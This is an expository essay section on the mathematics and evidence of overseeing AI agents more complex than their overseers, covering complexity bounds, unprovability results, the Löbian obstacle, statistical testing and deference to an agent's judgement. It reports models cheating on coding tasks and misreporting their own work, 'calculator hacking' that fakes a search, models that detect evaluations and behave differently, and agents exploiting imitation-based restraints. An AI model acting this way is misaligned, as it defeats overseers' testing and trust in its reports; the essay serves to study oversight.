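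### How shared knowledge changes the complexity gap

The coding bound also holds when the overseer can consult q. The overseer's loss on an output x is then at least K(x|q) − K(P|q), up to a constant. This bound depends on how much of the output cannot be explained using the overseer's resources.

Language shows how large the difference can be. In an alphabet of 32 equally likely letters, each character takes five bits. The guessers in Kolmogorov's Moscow experiments needed 1.4 bits or less, a saving of over 70%, because they knew the language and its literature. They had this saving before they knew anything about what the author would say next. An overseer who reads a model's reports in ordinary prose has the same advantage.

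The same is true of the agent as a whole. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 600 million of the model's billion bits follow from public text and code that the reviewer can consult. Given that material, the agent's complexity is 400 million bits, so the gap is about 400 million bits rather than 999 million. Access to q also shortens the overseer's description, which can widen the gap, but by at most the overseer's own complexity, a million bits here. When the agent is far more complex than the overseer, the gap in raw bits can therefore greatly overstate the problem but can understate it only slightly.

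People with different resources can still compare their figures. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that everyone agree on one simple reference machine and that each person put their languages, files and background knowledge into their own q.

However, shared knowledge helps only if it bears on the agent. Knowing English does not help a reviewer work out a random password that the agent has memorised. A small gap also does not guarantee easy oversight. If q contained the agent's training data, its training code and every random seed, a short instruction to repeat the training would reproduce the agent exactly. The gap would almost vanish, but the reviewer would have to repeat the whole training run and would still not understand the copy it produced.

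### Controlling without knowing

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that control, too, requires information, because every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Critics have found their definitions loose and their proof unconvincing. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) offers a version based on Kolmogorov complexity. If this version applied to oversight, a reviewer who kept an AI model under control would need to have a great deal of information in common with it.

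Ruffini treats the regulator R and the world W as two deterministic programs that exchange signals for N steps and produce a record, such as a series of room temperatures. With a thermostat, the temperature moves up and down in a regular cycle that is easy to describe. Without one, it follows the weather. Ruffini measures the regulator's success by the difference

Δ = K(record with the regulator off) − K(record with it on)

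His "complexity gap" compares two records, not an agent and an overseer. In his sense, the regulator "contains a model" of the world if the mutual information I(W:R) is positive, even if nothing in the regulator looks like a copy of the world. Even a basic thermostat qualifies, since its rule reflects that heating warms the room and that the room takes time to respond.

His theorem concerns someone who sees the record and asks which world and regulator produced it. If pairs of programs start with probabilities based on their lengths, then

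P(W,R | record) ≤ C × 2^(I(W:R) − Δ)

for some constant C. To derive this, Ruffini first shows that a pair's probability, given the record x, is about 2^(K(x) − K(W,R)). He then writes K(W,R) as K(W) + K(R) − I(W:R). The world must be at least about as complex as the record it produces without a regulator, so K(W) can be replaced by the complexity of that record, which gives the bound. Each bit by which the shared information falls short of Δ halves the most probability that the pair can have.

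The bound applies to one pair at a time, and there may be a vast number of pairs, so it does not support Ruffini's conclusion that the shared information is almost certainly within a few bits of Δ, or higher. Suppose a world contains 10,000 random bits and prints them unless it receives a signal, in which case it prints 10,000 zeros. The regulator always sends the signal. Δ is then about 10,000 bits, but the regulator's program is only a few bits long, so it can share only a few bits with the world. Each such pair has a probability of about 2^−10,000, as the theorem requires. But there are about 2^10,000 of these worlds, one for each random string, so their combined probability is not small.

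The regulator in this example is an off switch, so the result does not carry over to oversight in general. A 1,000-bit overseer can save at most about 1,000 bits in predicting the agent's 10,000 incompressible answers, but it can replace all of them with blanks by turning the agent off. When predicting, the overseer has to match what the agent does and cannot change it. The theorem about M^q, not Ruffini's, establishes the link between successful prediction and shared information.

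Ruffini's measure also rewards simplicity, so a model that makes the same harmful mistake every time can score well because its record is very simple. He suggests recording a weighted error instead, but that requires someone who can recognise an error.

An overseer needs more information to control the agent if it also wants to keep the agent's useful work. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 answers are harmful and their positions follow no pattern. Blocking every answer takes almost no information, but blocking exactly those 100 in advance takes about 800 bits, which is what it takes to specify them. By the law of information non-growth, an overseer who lacks those bits cannot expect to produce them by thinking, so it must inspect the answers or block some harmless ones too.

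## Proving that a complex agent is good or safe

An overseer who cannot predict an agent might still prove something about it, just as a mathematician can prove a fact about all prime numbers without listing them. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, studied this possibility for prediction programs. He asked whether a short program could predict well in general, and whether anyone could prove that a given program did.

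### Powerful predictors are complex

Legg's predictors guess each bit of a sequence before reading it. They can use unlimited time and memory, but they must always produce a guess. A predictor *learns* a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it, even if nobody can tell which mistake was the last. This standard is much more lenient than log loss.

Even so, no computable predictor learns every computable sequence. For any computable predictor p, we can build a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what p predicts from the earlier bits, so p is wrong every time. A program for this sequence needs only p and a few instructions for flipping its predictions, so the sequence's complexity is at most K(p) + c, where c is a constant.

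Now suppose that p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. The sequence that defeats p must then have a complexity above n, so

K(p) > n − c

Letting the predictor output probabilities doesn't help much. The program can write down whichever bit the predictor assigns the lower probability, and the predictor will then do no better than a coin toss.

Legg also shows that a predictor with this power needs only slightly more than n bits. Nearly all of those bits specify h, the number of programs of up to n bits that produce output forever. Before each guess, the predictor runs all programs of up to that length until h of them have produced enough output, then copies the next bit from one that matches the sequence so far. Programs that stop producing output eventually drop out, leaving only the h that never stop, and from some point on the predictor makes no mistakes.

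A simple predictor can still learn *some* very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence that starts with a billion random bits and continues with zeros. Another short program can learn any sequence that repeats a fixed block, however long and random the block is. A simple overseer can therefore learn to predict a complex agent whose behaviour settles into a simple pattern.

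The sequences that require a complex predictor are also extremely slow to compute. Legg proves that one short predictor learns every sequence for which some program computes the k-th bit in fewer than 2^k steps, for all large enough k. That predictor is too slow to be practical. If predictors also have limited time, a version of the complexity bound still holds, because a fast predictor fails on the sequence made by flipping each of its guesses, and that sequence is also fast to compute.

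### Power that nobody can prove

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference, and a program can list everything that follows from them. The standard example is ZFC, a set of axioms for set theory that is enough for almost all of mathematics. Legg shows that every such theory has a threshold m such that, for any n greater than m, the theory cannot prove of any particular program that it learns every sequence of complexity up to n.

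To see why, suppose the theory could prove this of some program. We could then write a search program that goes through all the theory's proofs until it finds one of this kind, then prints the predictor p that the proof is about. The search program must contain a description of the theory, which has a fixed length, and the number n, which takes about log n + 2 log log n bits. The complexity of p is at most the length of this search program. But if p has the power that the theory proved, its complexity must be at least about n. For large n, p cannot satisfy both bounds, so the proof cannot exist.

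Legg estimates that m is on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of theory and machine. He states the theorem for any consistent theory, meaning one that never proves a contradiction. But his argument needs the stronger assumption that the theory is *sound*, meaning that it proves only true statements, because he assumes that the p he finds is as powerful as the theory proves it to be.

We can still prove that powerful predictors exist. Legg's construction lists 2^(n+1) programs, one for each possible value of h, and at least one of them must work. Above the threshold, we cannot prove which one.

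Legg concluded that the development of very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental. But a reviewer who wants to know whether a model will write working software rarely needs a guarantee as broad as the one his theorem rules out, such as that the model would eventually learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits. The theorem does not rule out narrower proofs, such as one that a program sorts every list correctly, even if the program also contains a billion bits of unrelated data.

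### Complex and opaque

In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Wyeth uses Legg's complexity bound to argue that capable learners end up opaque. He labels the post "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification". In it he considers the hope of making AI safe by writing a short, elegant algorithm for intelligence. He thinks a fairly short algorithm is possible, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise.

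His main example is the transformer. Its training algorithm is fairly simple, but the trained model that people use is highly complicated. The trained model can also pick up new patterns from the text it is given. If it can learn every pattern up to some complexity, by Legg's theorem the model itself must be about that complex. A commenter on the post makes a similar point without the theorem. If an AI system knows that tires are usually black, either its programmers wrote this into the source code, along with a vast number of similar facts, or the system learned it.

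Legg's bound supports the claim that such a model must be complex, but not that it must be opaque, since a telephone directory is complex and anyone can read it. A model's learned information might consist of separate facts that are easy to look up, or of facts so entangled that nobody can separate them, and K would be the same in both cases. The bound also concerns predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to a given complexity. Applying it to real models requires the version with limited computing time, because without that limit Legg's short, slow predictor could learn anything a real computer is likely to produce.

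Wyeth's conclusion about safety needs less support. He argues that a short algorithm's safety depends on what it optimises, and that it is not safe just because it is short. A complicated algorithm that optimises the same thing may be about as safe.

### Chaitin's theorem

Legg adapted his search argument from one Chaitin developed in the early 1970s. Chaitin's theorem is that, for any consistent theory T that includes basic arithmetic, there is a threshold for n above which T cannot prove "K(x) > n" for any particular string x.

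Bédard defines the complexity of a theory, K(T), as the length of the shortest program that lists its theorems. Suppose we extend that program so that it stops at the first theorem of the form "K(x) > n" and prints the x in question. The extended program has a length of about

K(T) + log n + 2 log log n + c

If n is larger than this, a program of fewer than n bits prints x, so the theorem is false. But a consistent theory cannot prove a false statement of this kind. If K(x) is n or less, some program of at most n bits prints x, and the steps of its run amount to a proof that it does. The theory would then prove both "K(x) > n" and its negation.

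This is why Chaitin's theorem requires only consistency. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) states it for every consistent theory that contains Robinson arithmetic, a very weak set of axioms for addition and multiplication. A program can compute a suitable threshold from a description of the theory, but no program can then produce, for every such theory, a string whose complexity exceeds that threshold.

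Bédard suggests 5,000 bits as an illustrative figure for ZFC. Almost all 6,000-bit strings would then have a complexity above 5,000, but ZFC could not prove this for any of them. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) gives a rough upper limit of 100,000 bits for most natural choices of theory and machine. Both figures are far below the billion bits in the reviewer's example, so ZFC could not prove that the model's complexity is that high, even if it is.

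But an unprovable statement can still deserve great confidence. If someone tosses a fair coin 101,000 times, the chance that the record of the tosses has a complexity of 100,000 bits or less is below 2^−999. They can be practically certain that the complexity is higher, although ZFC cannot prove it.

Chaitin concluded more broadly that a theory's theorems cannot be much more complex than the theory itself. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) describes criticism of this reading by the philosophers Michiel van Lambalgen, Don Fallis and Panu Raatikainen. Raatikainen's main objection was that the threshold depends heavily on the choice of universal machine.

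A simple example also shows that the lesson is wrong if we measure complexity by K. Calude and Jürgensen, in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, point out that ordinary arithmetic proves "n + 1 = 1 + n" for every number n. Since n can be arbitrarily complex, so can these statements. They show that Chaitin's principle does hold for a different measure, a statement's complexity minus its length. That version does not stop us from proving things about complex agents, because a statement that includes an agent's full code is at least as long as the code, so its complexity cannot exceed its length by much.

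### A safety theorem with a gap

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) applies Chaitin's argument to AI safety. The paper treats each interaction with an AI system as a string x containing the input, the system's output and the policy the output must follow. For a self-driving car, these might be the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, the car's next move, and a minimum stopping distance. The verifier is a sound formal theory that certifies an interaction by proving P(x), the statement that the output complies with the policy.

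Hasan's theorem is that, for all sufficiently large n, the verifier cannot prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n

This is correct, but the proof doesn't depend on safety. Proving the whole statement would require proving "K(x) > n", which Chaitin's theorem already shows is impossible. The same proof would work if P(x) were "x is a string".

Hasan then concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above any given level of complexity. This does not follow, because a verifier only has to prove P(x). It does not have to prove that x is complex, which it may be unable to do. For example, if the policy is "the output ends in 0" and x is written with the output last, the verifier can prove that the output complies by reading the last bit of x, no matter how complex x is. This policy also meets Hasan's "richness" assumption, which requires compliant strings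 to make up at least a fixed fraction of the strings of infinitely many lengths, since here they make up half.

The same applies to any policy that a program can check. For example, if the stopping distance can be calculated from the speeds and positions recorded in x, a record of that calculation is a proof that the car complied.

The conclusion would hold if no program could list all the compliant interactions. A program can list everything a verifier approves by going through the verifier's proofs, so the verifier would have to miss some compliant interactions. Only finitely many strings fall below any given level of complexity, so some of the missed interactions would lie above it. For example, the output might be a program, and the policy might require that it never delete a payment record, whatever its input. No verifier can certify every program that complies with this policy. But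 this follows from Alan Turing's proof that no program can always decide whether any given program halts, and it does not depend on the complexity of the interaction.

Hasan's abstract also describes a threshold beyond which no compliant interaction can be certified. That would require the set of compliant interactions to be *immune*, meaning infinite but with no program that can list infinitely many of its members. A sound verifier could then approve only finitely many interactions, and the most complex of these would set the threshold. Calude and Jürgensen give an example of an immune set, the strings whose complexity is greater than their length. Realistic safety policies are unlikely to produce immune sets. If doing nothing always complies, a program can go through every possible input and list the interaction in which the system does nothing in response, and these inputs include every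 level of complexity.

Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output, which would save the verifier from searching for one but could not help if the theory contained no such proof.

### Programs that consult their own verifier

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a limit that does not involve description length. They consider an AI system that either answers a question or abstains, and define three properties:

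- The system is *accurate* if it never gives a false answer.
- A group of people *trust* the system if they assume that it is accurate.
- The system has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a person can provably solve a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

Their theorem is that no system can have all three properties.

Suppose a checker, A, reads programs and answers "harmless", "harmful" or "don't know". Someone writes a program that runs A on the program's own code. The program deletes the payment records if A answers "harmless" and does nothing otherwise. Answering "harmless" would therefore make A wrong, so an accurate checker never gives this answer. The program then does nothing and is harmless. Anyone who trusts A can use this argument to conclude that the program is harmless, but A cannot give that answer.

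This version assumes that A always halts and does nothing harmful itself. Panigrahy and Sharan's main proof is about whether a program halts, and also covers checkers that may run forever. Retraining A to recognise the troublesome program does not solve the problem, because someone can write another program that consults the retrained A.

The theorem does not show that people reason better than the checker, A. People have proved only that the program is harmless *if A is accurate*, which A could prove too. To conclude that the program is harmless, they must assume that A is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan allow this assumption to rest on testing, in which case the conclusion is no more certain than the tests. Someone could also write a program that consults a human reviewer and does the opposite of what the reviewer predicts.

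The theorem doesn't depend on the checker's complexity either. The program is only a few lines longer than A, and the method works equally well against a tiny checker and a billion-bit one. Legg's proof also uses a program that does the opposite of what a predictor expects, but his result comes from counting that program's bits, while this one comes entirely from the program's ability to run the checker on itself.

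Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to checkers that use randomness. They call such a checker calibrated if its probability of answering "halts" is within 0.25 of the program's probability of halting. They describe a program that runs the checker on the program's own code many times and does the opposite of the majority answer. A calibrated checker must always abstain on this program, even though the program halts with a probability of at least 0.99.

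They acknowledge that these are worst cases, and that an accurate and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. In the example, the overseer's only error is failing to approve a harmless program, since an accurate checker never approves a harmful one. The agent also needs enough computing time to run the checker, which it might not have if the checker is slow enough.

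### Verifying every possible agent

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, draws a much stronger conclusion, that a system cannot be both generally intelligent and verifiably safe over time. He relies on Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result about halting to other properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others do not, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. He argues that restricting attention to finite hardware does not remove the difficulty, because Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure.

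These theorems concern algorithms that must work for every program or every finite structure. Despite Rice's theorem, one can prove that a particular program is harmless, such as one that prints 0 and halts. A reviewer has only one model to judge. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can settle whether a fixed finite system is safe, although the search may take impossibly long. Developers can also choose to build systems whose safety they can prove.

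He then shows that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every self-rewriting system whether its next rewrite will preserve a safety property. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate of safety.

A simple counterexample shows that this does not follow. Suppose a system is safe if it answers every input, and rewrites follow one rule. If the system gives the same number for inputs 0 and 1, its successor answers every input with that number plus one. Otherwise, its successor never answers anything. A system that starts by answering 0 to everything will next answer 1, then 2, and so on. It never stops changing, yet a short proof by induction shows that it will always answer. The rule still satisfies the conditions of his theorem, because it makes other safe systems unsafe, such as one that repeats its input. The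 theorem rules out a single method that judges every system correctly, but it does not rule out a proof that this particular system stays safe.

As with the accuracy result, the agent's description length doesn't matter. Rice's theorem follows from the unsolvability of the halting problem, and the standard proof that the problem is unsolvable uses a program that does the opposite of what a checker predicts about it.

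### The Löbian obstacle

An agent can also be unable to prove that a successor's reasoning is sound even when the two are equally complex. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that a theory can prove "if A is provable, then A is true" only if it can already prove A.

The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose that a theory T proves "if A is provable, then A is true". Adding "A is false" to T gives a new theory, which proves that T cannot prove A. But if T cannot prove A, adding "A is false" to T cannot lead to a contradiction, so the new theory has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, the new theory must be inconsistent. Since adding "A is false" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves A.

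*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that may act only once it has proved some statement A. The machine builds an assistant that uses the same axioms and rules, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine now knows that A is provable, but it cannot conclude that A is true. It has to obtain the proof and check every line, even though it knows the proof will pass.

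Letting the machine act whenever it proves that A is provable fixes this case but not others. For example, the machine might prove "either A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. Weaver proposes a separate notion, calling a statement *assertible* if there is a perfect rational justification for it. His system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. It avoids contradiction because it has no general rule that assertible statements are true.

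Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, apply Löb's theorem to an agent deciding whether to rewrite itself. The agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A second component, the suggester, proposes alternatives with proofs that they are at least as good as the default. The agent checks each proof and takes the proposed action only if the proof is valid.

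Suppose the suggester proposes replacing the agent with a successor of the same design. The agent can see from the successor's code that it will take either its default action or one it has proved to be at least as good. To conclude that the successor will choose well, the agent needs to know that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same theory, then by Löb's theorem the agent can prove this only if it can already prove that no action is worse than the default. An agent that uses ZFC therefore cannot use this argument to justify even an obviously safe rewrite.

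Adding an axiom that makes the agent trust its successor leads to a different problem, which Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox. They imagine an agent that wants someone to press a button but doesn't mind when. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or prove that the button will be pressed later, so waiting seems safe. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

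One way around the obstacle is a series of theories in which each adds an axiom scheme asserting that whatever the previous theory proves is true. An agent that uses the seventh extension of ZFC can trust a successor that uses the sixth, but after seven rewrites it runs out of extensions. Fallenstein and Soares also describe an infinite series of sound theories in which an agent that uses one theory can trust a successor that uses the next, so the rewrites can go on indefinitely. The infinite series works only for certain kinds of statement, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world" in a world that a program can simulate.

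A complexity gap does not cause the obstacle, which arises even when the agent's successor is an exact copy and the agent can read all of its code. A much simpler overseer can avoid the obstacle by using a stronger theory, whose extra axiom scheme takes very little space to describe. The overseer can then accept the argument that an agent of Fallenstein and Soares's design will do at least as well as its default. The argument relies on the agent's proof checker, which can be short. The suggester can contain a billion bits that nobody understands, because the agent never acts on the suggester's proposals without a valid proof. The guarantee requires a formal definition of a good outcome.

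*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) explains that Löb's theorem also applies to notions other than proof, such as knowledge, if they satisfy certain conditions. But Demski, Hsia and Rapoport write in *Understanding Trust* (2025) that it does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, an observation they credit to Stuart Armstrong. They say one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. They want such trust to be possible even when the first agent cannot predict what the second will do. Fallenstein and Soares had warned that using probabilities might not be enough, since an earlier system that did so ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

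Demski and colleagues sketch proofs that certain expected-utility maximisers would have no reason to modify themselves. The proofs assume that the agent's environment rewards it only for what it does, not for how it reasons. For an agent that chooses its actions one at a time, their simplest proof also assumes that its choices work well together. They are dissatisfied with this proof because the agent's trust in itself comes from "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good.

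## Confidence in average behaviour, simple properties and better judgement

An overseer can be confident about an agent without proving anything or predicting exactly what the agent will do. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster cannot predict the grandmaster's tenth move. Anyone who could predict every move could play those moves and would be as strong as the grandmaster. But the beginner can be almost certain of losing. Researchers in agent foundations call this *Vingean uncertainty*, after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about how hard it is to portray characters more intelligent than their author.

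Suppose the grandmaster makes 40 moves, and the beginner can always narrow the next one down to three equally likely candidates. The beginner's total log loss on the moves is then about 63 bits. If the beginner also predicts their own defeat with 99% confidence and loses, the log loss on that prediction is less than 0.015 bits. The two forecasts are compatible because the beginner spreads probability over 3^40 sequences of moves, nearly all of which end in the beginner's defeat.

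The same goes for any property with a short description. If S is the finite set of outputs with the property, an overseer can assign equal probability to every member of S and zero to all other outputs. This distribution P is about as simple as S, and it gives the property a probability of 1. The coding bound keeps the probability of each complex output tiny, but it doesn't limit their total. It therefore allows the overseer to be certain that the output will have the property, with or without a reason to believe it.

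In chess, confidence that a grandmaster will beat a much weaker player comes from past results. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 800 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 0.99, so two four-digit numbers are enough for a confident forecast, even though neither describes how the grandmaster plays. The forecast assumes that the grandmaster wants to win. A grandmaster who had taken a bribe to lose would have the same rating and make equally unpredictable moves. Likewise, an agent's skill is a reason to expect it to achieve its aims, but not to expect those aims to be good.

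### Testing on random cases

Suppose the reviewer draws cases at random from the work the model will do and finds no failures. If the model fails on 0.1% of cases or more, the chance that it passes all n independent tests is at most 0.999^n, which drops below 1% at n = 4,603. After 4,603 tests without a failure, the reviewer therefore has 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

This calculation does not depend on the agent's complexity, so it would be the same for a thermostat and a billion-bit model. The reviewer needs only a pass or a fail for each answer, and does not try to work out how the model produces it.

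"99% confidence" means that an agent with a failure rate of 0.1% or more would pass the test at most 1% of the time. It does not necessarily mean that this agent is 99% likely to be reliable. The two figures are almost the same if the reviewer initially considers all failure rates equally likely. But if the reviewer initially believes that only one such agent in a thousand is flawless and that the rest fail on exactly 0.1% of cases, the probability that this agent is flawless is only about 9% after it passes the same test.

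Complexity matters again if someone chooses the agent *because* it passed. There are about 2^1,000,000,000 possible billion-bit models, and some very unreliable ones will pass any set of 4,603 tests by luck. To have the same confidence in whichever model a search through all of them finds, the reviewer would need about 690 billion tests. Learning theorists call this kind of result an Occam bound. The reviewer can avoid the problem by drawing new test cases after the model is final.

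The reviewer must also recognise a failure when they see one. The online author peralice at first did not when testing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating on programming tasks (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). An automated grader flagged some solutions, but peralice took the flags for false alarms because of how the model described its work. The model had in fact misreported the numbers in its own code.

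### Failures too rare to find by testing

A failure rate just under 0.1% would still mean almost a million failures in a billion requests. The reviewer would need about 4.6 billion tests with no failures to show with 99% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

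Jones and colleagues try to close this gap by getting more than a pass or fail from each query. A model that refuses a dangerous request nearly every time may still comply once in 10,000 attempts. They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*, p. They convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot the highest scores against the logarithm of the number of queries. The points tend to fall on a straight line, which they fit to the ten highest scores and extend to estimate the worst query's score in a much larger set.

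They tried this on two of Anthropic's 2024 models and their base models, using requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the risk among 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. In their tests of worst-query forecasts, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

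The method reaches further because it assumes that the line continues. If a model misbehaves only when it receives one particular 100-bit password, the ten highest scores will not show it. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues come close to this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations between users and an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then measured the actual rates after release. Across three models, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

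The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the true rate was 35.2, a factor of 21 higher. Williams and colleagues attribute this mostly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, not to changes in what users asked. Overall, a naive forecast that nothing would change from the previous model did about as well as the simulation. But in the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which a reviewer most needs to know about, the simulation did better in 8.

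### Agents that notice the test

The sampling argument also fails if the agent behaves differently because it is being tested. Ebtekar and colleagues' "saferous" model, which is safe only while some condition holds, would pass every test if the condition were "this is a test".

A model can often easily tell a test from real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own past work. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, and 5.38% of real conversations. The figure was 5.12% for the simulated deployment, which draws its cases from real traffic and so removes most of the clues that a record is a test.

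*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

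The sampling argument still works if the agent considers that it might be in a test but would have behaved the same way regardless. But suppose, as a bad case, that the agent spots 96% of tests, behaves perfectly whenever it does, and never mistakes real use for a test. Only 4% of the tests can then reveal a failure, so the 4,603 clean results would show only that the failure rate in real use is below 2.5%, not 0.1%. If the agent spotted every test, the results would show nothing about real use.

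Evidence on how much behaviour changes is mixed. peralice added a line to a task telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the other direction when they compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose substantially improved its results if the stated purpose was correct and substantially worsened them if it was not. A model's guess about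 a test's purpose may therefore matter more than whether it notices the test, and test results can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

Developers do not always report how much evaluation awareness changes a model's behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness linked to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. He complains that the company says little or nothing about whether this awareness improved or worsened the model's behaviour, or by how much. Without that information, a reviewer cannot correct the failure rate measured in testing.

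### Why simple exceptions never go away

Tests that find no failures can show that failures are rare, but not that they never happen. An overseer who weighs every possible explanation, as in the universal mixture M, can never entirely rule out an exception with a short description.

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this matters when developers use a predictor to restrain an agent. Developers train an imitator to predict what trusted people would do. They then train an agent to earn as much reward as possible, with a penalty for diverging from the imitator. The divergence is the average excess loss from using the imitator's probabilities to predict the agent's actions. OpenAI used a form of this method for ChatGPT. Developers hope the agent will avoid anything the trusted people would never do.

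Suppose an ideal imitator uses the universal mixture, and let E be an event that has not happened yet. For every hypothesis ν about how the people behave, the mixture also contains a twin that matches ν until E happens and then describes an agent that pursues the reward by any means. The twin's program is at most Δ bits longer, which is enough to specify E, the reward, a number used in the search for a good policy, and some fixed instructions. The twin therefore starts with at least 2^−Δ times ν's weight. The two make identical predictions until E happens, so data from before E cannot change the ratio of their weights.

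When E happens, the mixture gives the reward-seeking behaviour a share of at least 2^−Δ. An agent that switches to this behaviour incurs a total penalty of at most about Δ bits.

Suppose Δ is 100. A probability of 2^−100 is effectively zero in a forecast of what people will do. But it restrains an agent by only 100 bits in total, or a tenth of a bit per action over 1,000 actions. An agent trained to maximise reward can seek out behaviour that random chance would almost never produce.

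More training data barely helps. It can only use up simple events, so that the simplest event yet to happen takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this event's complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They illustrate this by comparing the simplest thing that happened to someone for the first time in the past month with the simplest thing that first happened to them in the second month of their life.

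Ordinary imitation also controls the divergence in the wrong direction. Training penalizes an imitator heavily for giving almost no probability to something people do, but only lightly for giving a little probability to something they never do. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, yet will occasionally do things people never would.

Cohen and colleagues tested the idea on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model they described as nearly state of the art. They found that it tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and that an agent trained with Mixtral as its restraint exploited this. They called the result bad but not catastrophic, and said that systems at the time were too weak to show the theoretical failure exactly. The argument also requires the policies with the highest rewards to be simple in practice, which the experiment did not establish. Mixtral is now far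 behind the best models, so the result is evidence that the effect can occur in a trained model, but it does not show how large the effect is today.

One proposed imitator asks for help when it is uncertain instead of spreading its probability over everything people might do. The ideal version is also impossible to run in practice, and the researchers had no way to test it.

### Adopting the agent's judgement

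An overseer can also use an agent's opinions without predicting them. In 1988 the logician Haim Gaifman gave a formal definition of treating someone as an expert. If P is the overseer's probability and Q is the agent's, the overseer defers to the agent about a claim A if

P(A | Q(A) = q) = q

for every value of q that the overseer thinks possible. On learning that the agent gives the claim a probability of 0.9, for example, the overseer does the same. Four years earlier, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen had proposed a similar rule, called Reflection, for a person's attitude to their own future opinions.

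The rule requires only that the overseer's present probability equal the average of the values q might take, so the overseer doesn't need to know what q will be. Suppose a reviewer initially gives each of 10,000 yes/no claims a probability of 0.5, and expects the agent to report either 0.99 or 0.01 on each, with equal chances and no visible pattern. Predicting all the reports would take 10,000 bits. But if the reports are calibrated, adopting them reduces the reviewer's expected loss on the claims from 10,000 bits to about 808. A simple overseer can do this because "adopt the reported probability" is a very short rule. The information comes from the agent's reports, so this is consistent with the law of information non-growth.

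Gaifman's rule needs care when the overseer knows something the agent doesn't. A reviewer who has just heard that the payment records moved to another server should not adopt the agent's older estimate of where they are. The philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes experts who have more information from experts who are better at evaluating it. With an expert who is better at evaluating information, the overseer should adopt the expert's probability conditional on the overseer's evidence.

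The rule is also too strict for an agent that is unsure of its own opinions. If the overseer learns all of the agent's probabilities and adopts them, the overseer becomes certain what those probabilities are, so the agent must have been certain of this too. In 2021 Kevin Dorst and colleagues proposed a weaker condition called total trust. Whenever the overseer learns that the agent's estimate of some quantity is at least t, the overseer's own estimate must also be at least t. They proved that this holds for every quantity exactly when the overseer would be willing to let the agent's probabilities guide any decision in place of the overseer's own, which comes close to what endorsing an agent means.

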